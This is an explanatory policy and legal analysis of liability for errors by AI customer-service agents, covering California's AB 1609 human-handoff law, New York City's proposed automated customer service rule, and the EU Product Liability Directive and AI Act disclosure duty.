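A customer normally claims against the deployer, because her contract is with the deployer. Her claim depends on how the wrong answer hurt her. If the agent refuses a refund that the shop owes, her contract entitles her to the money. But suppose the shop allows refunds for 30 days, and on day 10 the agent tells her she has 60. If she waits until day 45 and loses the refund, she can argue negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did against Air Canada, because she relied on the answer. Her claim would be much weaker if she had first asked on day 45, because she would already have missed the deadline.

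The shop can try to recover its costs from the vendor. If a shop employee typed the wrong limit into the returns page, the vendor did nothing wrong. If the vendor changed the agent without notice, the shop may have a claim, though the two sides may disagree about what their contract allowed, as they did in the dispute over Tessa. Software contracts also commonly cap what the vendor has to pay, often at a year's fees. Under such a cap, a shop that pays its vendor $2,000 a month would recover at most $24,000, even if the agent's mistake cost it $60,000. The model's developer may have a contract with the vendor but none with the shop or the customer.

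Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer they have no contract with, often without proving that it was careless. But it mainly covers injuries and damaged property. US courts generally don't apply it to purely financial losses, and they are still working out when software counts as a product. A customer who lost a refund therefore has little prospect of recovering it from the company that trained the model.

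Most of the legal responsibility falls on the deployer. This is partly reasonable, because the deployer chooses the agent's tasks, but the vendor may update the model without telling the deployer. A large bank can insist on advance notice of updates, full access to the logs and a higher cap on the vendor's liability, while a small shop usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms.

### Why small losses seldom reach court

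Suppose a customer has a 70% chance of winning back $45. The court charges a $30 fee, which she recovers if she wins, and the case takes two hours of her time, worth $18 an hour. On average she loses by suing:

$$0.7 \times (45 + 30) - 30 - 2 \times 18 = -13.50$$

With $650 at stake, roughly Moffatt's loss, the same calculation gives an average gain of $410. But Moffatt's dispute took far more than two hours, so even that claim was less worthwhile than that figure suggests.

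Customers must first notice the mistake. They can then sometimes sue together, but the claims of the phone company's 200 misled customers total only $6,000, which would barely pay a lawyer for a few days. Many US companies also have customers agree to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator, and in 2011 the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on class actions in one such agreement.

A public agency can act for all 200 at once, so its rules matter more than private lawsuits for losses of this size. Legislators in 37 US states have introduced more than 120 bills on chatbots, but Sundaram reports that few if any of them focus on customer service. A California law and a proposed New York City rule, both from the autumn of 2026, do focus on it. The city's administration calls its proposal the first of its kind in the country, though California's governor had signed the state's law three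 weeks earlier.

### California's AB 1609

AB 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers customers whose account address is in California and businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, far more than the kettle shop takes in.

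During its regular business hours, a covered company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person, such as a menu option or a spoken request. This applies to phone lines as well as chatbots. The company must then make a good faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give her an appointment within one business day. Once she reaches an employee, the company must try not to keep her waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time, or more than an hour in total. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

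The law also forbids companies from presenting a chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person is likely to think the chatbot is human, the company must clearly disclose that it is not. A large company whose bot signs its replies "Sam", as Cursor's did, would probably have to add this disclosure.

Several exceptions limit how much the law helps. It defines "services" as those that customers pay for and excludes services with a free option, so a Californian who lost a free Facebook account, as Jasmine Ault did in Toronto, probably couldn't rely on it. Credit reporting agencies are exempt, and so are hospitals, even for billing and appointments. Telephone and water services are exempt if they comply with the state utility commission's rules. A pharmacy can meet the deadline by returning a call within one business hour. If a company's service is open ten hours a day, five days a week, the duty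 covers only about 30% of the week, so someone whose card stops working at three in the morning may still have only the AI agent to turn to.

Under the enacted text, a company faces a penalty of up to $5,000 for its first violation and $10,000 for any later one, and the attorney general gets no power to issue regulations. Published summaries differ from the text. PYMNTS gives fines of up to $5,000 per violation, while GovBuddy's own summary gives a maximum of $10,000 and says the attorney general can issue regulations. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it, but they keep their rights under other laws.

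The text doesn't define how to count violations, which could matter more than the penalty amounts. If 100 customers ask for a person and don't get one, and each counts as a separate violation, the penalties could reach $995,000. If the whole failure counts as one initial violation, the maximum is $5,000, or 0.001% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

Prosecutors may also find it hard to prove a violation. A company satisfies the good faith duty if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance, so a 40-minute wait isn't necessarily a violation. The company can also avoid liability if an emergency or a computer outage prevented it from complying. This defense may cover long waits when its AI provider fails and every customer needs an employee.

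### The dispute over the 15 minutes

A regional branch of the Communications Workers of America, whose members include call centre staff, sponsored the bill. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), a coalition of unions argues that companies use chatbots to replace qualified people, and that the chatbots get stuck in loops and give stock answers. The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, but the Verizon complaints and the tests of support agents suggest that their criticism of the service has some basis. The committee also quotes Sam Altman's claim that an AI support agent "does not make mistakes", which those tests contradict.

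Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's office (2026) made a narrower case for his bill. It accepted that automated systems can handle routine requests efficiently, but argued that they struggle with requests that need judgement or flexibility, and that delays can cut people off from medicines, travel and utilities. The committee added that the bill doesn't prohibit chatbots and applies only to very large companies.

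An early draft of the California bill gave companies five minutes to connect a customer to a person. In March, Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) acknowledged that reaching a person can be hard, but called the response times too rigid and objected that gaps in enforcement undermined the bill's own goals. A short limit is expensive to meet because demand for customer service can change quickly. Suppose an airline has 100 employees who each handle six calls an hour, and a storm brings 1,000 calls in one hour. By the end of that hour, 400 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait 40 minutes. The airline would need 134 employees to keep every wait under 15 minutes, and 154 to keep every wait under five.

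In April, a business coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce also objected to the bill's scope. CalChamber (2026) pointed out that the draft was not limited to paid services, seemed to require a phone line, and left it unclear whether a Californian studying in New York could demand service on California time. GovTech reports that lobbyists at one point asked for up to an hour to connect a customer.

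CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows how much the bill changed over successive drafts. The table's early limits on hold times and hours of service come from CalChamber's letter.

| | Draft of early 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a person | Within 5 minutes | Good faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Time on hold | Under 5 minutes at once, 10 in total | Good faith effort to stay within 15 minutes at once, an hour in total |
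| Hours of service | 8 am to 6 pm | The company's regular customer service hours |
| Phone line | Required of some companies | Not required of companies that had no phone service on 1 January 2027 |
| Services with a free option | Apparently included | Excluded |
| Complaints about not reaching a person | The company must have a process for them | No such duty |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000, for a pattern of violations | Up to $5,000, then $10,000, with no need to show a pattern |

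Most of these changes address a specific objection. The appointment option lets the airline handle the storm without hiring anyone. Its 100 employees can take 750 of the 1,000 callers within 15 minutes, and it can book the other 250 for the next business day. The airline gains this flexibility by making those customers wait, which matters a good deal if their flight leaves that evening.

The June draft of the bill that the Senate committee was analysing already excluded services with a free option. The trade group InternetWorks's objection to the committee, that the bill treated a free app like a paid subscription, was therefore out of date. The group's broader point, that an online marketplace may need different rules from other businesses, still applies to the enacted law.

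The enacted law also omits two useful requirements from an earlier draft. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the draft required companies to estimate the wait and to let the customer choose between text, email and phone. Dropping the complaints process was probably a greater loss, because a record of customers who could not reach anyone would show where handoffs fail. The Assembly approved the final version by 58 votes to 18.

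PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building the handoff to a human into their products. Zendesk has also stopped charging companies for conversations with its agent that their own employees have to finish.

### New York City's proposed rule

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service on 20 October 2026. It would apply to companies of any size that do business in the city and use technology for all or "substantially all" of the communication in their customer service. This definition includes old phone menus as well as AI agents. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, failing to tell consumers clearly, at the start, that they aren't dealing with a human would be a deceptive practice.

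Under New York City's draft rule, Brinsa explains, the city presumes that a company is breaking the rule if it offers customers no route to a person, but the company can try to prove otherwise. This makes the draft more flexible than the requirement Gold (2026) describes in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, which is a quick connection to a person when a chatbot can't help. The usual route would be a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", which puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait.

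If no employee is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company can offer an alternative, such as publishing the hours when staff are working, providing an email address, or letting the customer leave a message and promising a reply by a stated time. A small shop could comply cheaply, but an email address is little help to a customer who needs a stolen card blocked tonight.

The proposal would also require a company that promises customer service to provide it in a "reasonable and timely manner". It could not repeatedly and unreasonably send customers to menus that don't address their problem, or answer them with irrelevant or wrong information. A wrong answer could therefore count against a company even if the customer could easily have reached an employee. It is less clear whether a single wrong cancellation fee would be enough.

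At least once a year, companies would have to count how many automated interactions they resolved without a transfer to a person, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure is a check on the first. Suppose a company reports that it resolved 70,000 of 100,000 interactions, but 25,000 of the 100,000 came from customers who were back within three days. Some may have had a new question, but so many returns would suggest that the company counts cases as resolved too readily. But Brinsa notes that the required records would show only whether a customer reached a person, entered a queue or got an alternative, not whether anyone then corrected the charge.

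Companies would owe restitution to the customers they harmed, as well as fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. A hundred separate violations would cost $344,575 in fines, about a third of the maximum in California. But restitution makes the company pay for more of the harm it causes. In the cost model with the $1,000 errors, restitution can make a profitable but harmful release unprofitable. California's penalties depend on whether a customer can reach a person, so they make an agent more expensive but don't rise with the cost of its mistakes.

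Under one clause, which applies beyond customer service, using or relying on a technology would be no defence to a violation of any law or rule that the department enforces. In September the department and two other city agencies had already said that a business can't escape responsibility for a deceptive statement "because it was generated by a chatbot", but their declaration set no new legal standard. The clause would put the principle into the city's rules, so a company couldn't use Air Canada's argument there. The clause probably wouldn't have applied to the city's own MyCity chatbot, because the consumer law behind it covers loans and the sale, lease or rental of goods and services.

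That law is also part of the reason the city needs a rule. It prohibits deceptive and "unconscionable" trade practices, but the department can't challenge a practice as unconscionable until it completes a lengthy rulemaking process, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). A bill introduced in the City Council on 12 November would let it act faster. The department can already subpoena documents and sue companies for restitution and penalties.

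WilmerHale still listed the chatbot rule as a proposal on 17 November, two days before its scheduled public hearing. Samuel Levine, who heads the department, had said the starting date would depend on how many comments the department received, and that companies would then have a transition period. Companies therefore can't yet know exactly what the city will require or when.

The US Chamber of Commerce has objected to other AI bills before the City Council, and some of its arguments apply here too. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, argues that broad definitions of "chatbot" could capture routine customer service tools, and that local rules add to the confusion for companies that serve several places. The definition in the city's customer service proposal is broad enough to include phone menus, but a caller stuck in a menu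 has the same problem as one stuck with an AI agent. The conflict with California also looks manageable. A large company could offer a one-step route to a person with an estimated wait, and either answer within 15 minutes or book a call for the next business day, though it would still have to keep New York's yearly counts.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a distant server. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. The manufacturer of a support agent would usually be the vendor, but a company that builds its own agent could count as the manufacturer. The developer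 of a defective model can also be liable, as the maker of a component.

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and loss of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer who misses a refund or pays the wrong cancellation fee has to rely on contract and consumer law. An invasion of privacy doesn't by itself create a claim under the directive either, though it may under EU data protection law.

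The directive could cover a consumer agent that deletes a family's photos, or one that sets a medication reminder for the wrong date if the patient becomes ill as a result. A chatbot that gives harmful dieting advice, as Tessa did, is a harder case because the directive treats software as a product, but not information itself. Courts will have to decide whether the bad advice shows a defect in the software.

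If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. This gives vendors a reason to keep records that show how a harmful answer came about. The European Commission also proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that talk directly to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is usually the vendor, or a company that has built an agent under its own name. Violators can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. This disclosure duty doesn't require a handoff to a human, and a customer who knows she is talking to software may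 still have no reason to doubt its answer about a refund.

### Detection, repair and access

The table compares how the rules address three problems: discovering errors, putting them right, and reaching a person.

| Rule | Discovering errors | Putting errors right | Reaching a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and consumer law | Relies mostly on customers noticing | Compensation for those who claim or whose case an agency takes up | Usually no specific duty |
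| AB 1609 | No duty | No compensation under this law | Good faith duty for large companies |
| New York City's proposal | Yearly counts, including repeat contacts | Restitution | A route to a person or an alternative |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Courts can order disclosure of evidence | Compensation for injury, property and data | No duty |
| EU AI Act's disclosure duty | People know that the answer comes from AI | No compensation under this duty | No duty |

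Even if all these provisions had applied to the kettle shop, they would have done little about its wrong refund rule. The agent wrongly refused 30 people, and seven of them insisted on an employee. A right to reach a person would have made things easier for those seven, but the other 23 believed the agent and didn't ask. New York's yearly count would hardly have revealed the problem either. Even if all seven had come back within 72 hours, they would have been seven among some 365,000 conversations that year. The shop found the fault because it monitored reversed refund decisions every day, which none of these provisions requires.

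Restitution could help the 23 if someone identifies them. That can become impossible if a company deletes its conversations, and the New York counts wouldn't replace the missing records. Requiring companies to keep the trajectories and the version of the policy for as long as customers can bring claims would do more to repair the harm than a higher fine.

Access rules can still help indirectly. A company that must let customers reach a person has to keep some employees or contractors to answer them, and they can take over when the company switches off its agent. They also hear about faults that the agent misses. But this works only if the company lets them reverse the agent's decisions and records when they do. AB 1609 requires neither, so a company could comply by connecting a customer within 15 minutes to an employee who can only repeat the agent's refusal.

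None of these rules requires deployers to measure an ordinary support agent's failure rate before release. A California company could put an untested agent in charge of billing disputes on 1 January and comply with AB 1609, as long as it disclosed the chatbot where necessary and made the required effort to connect customers to a person when they asked for one.
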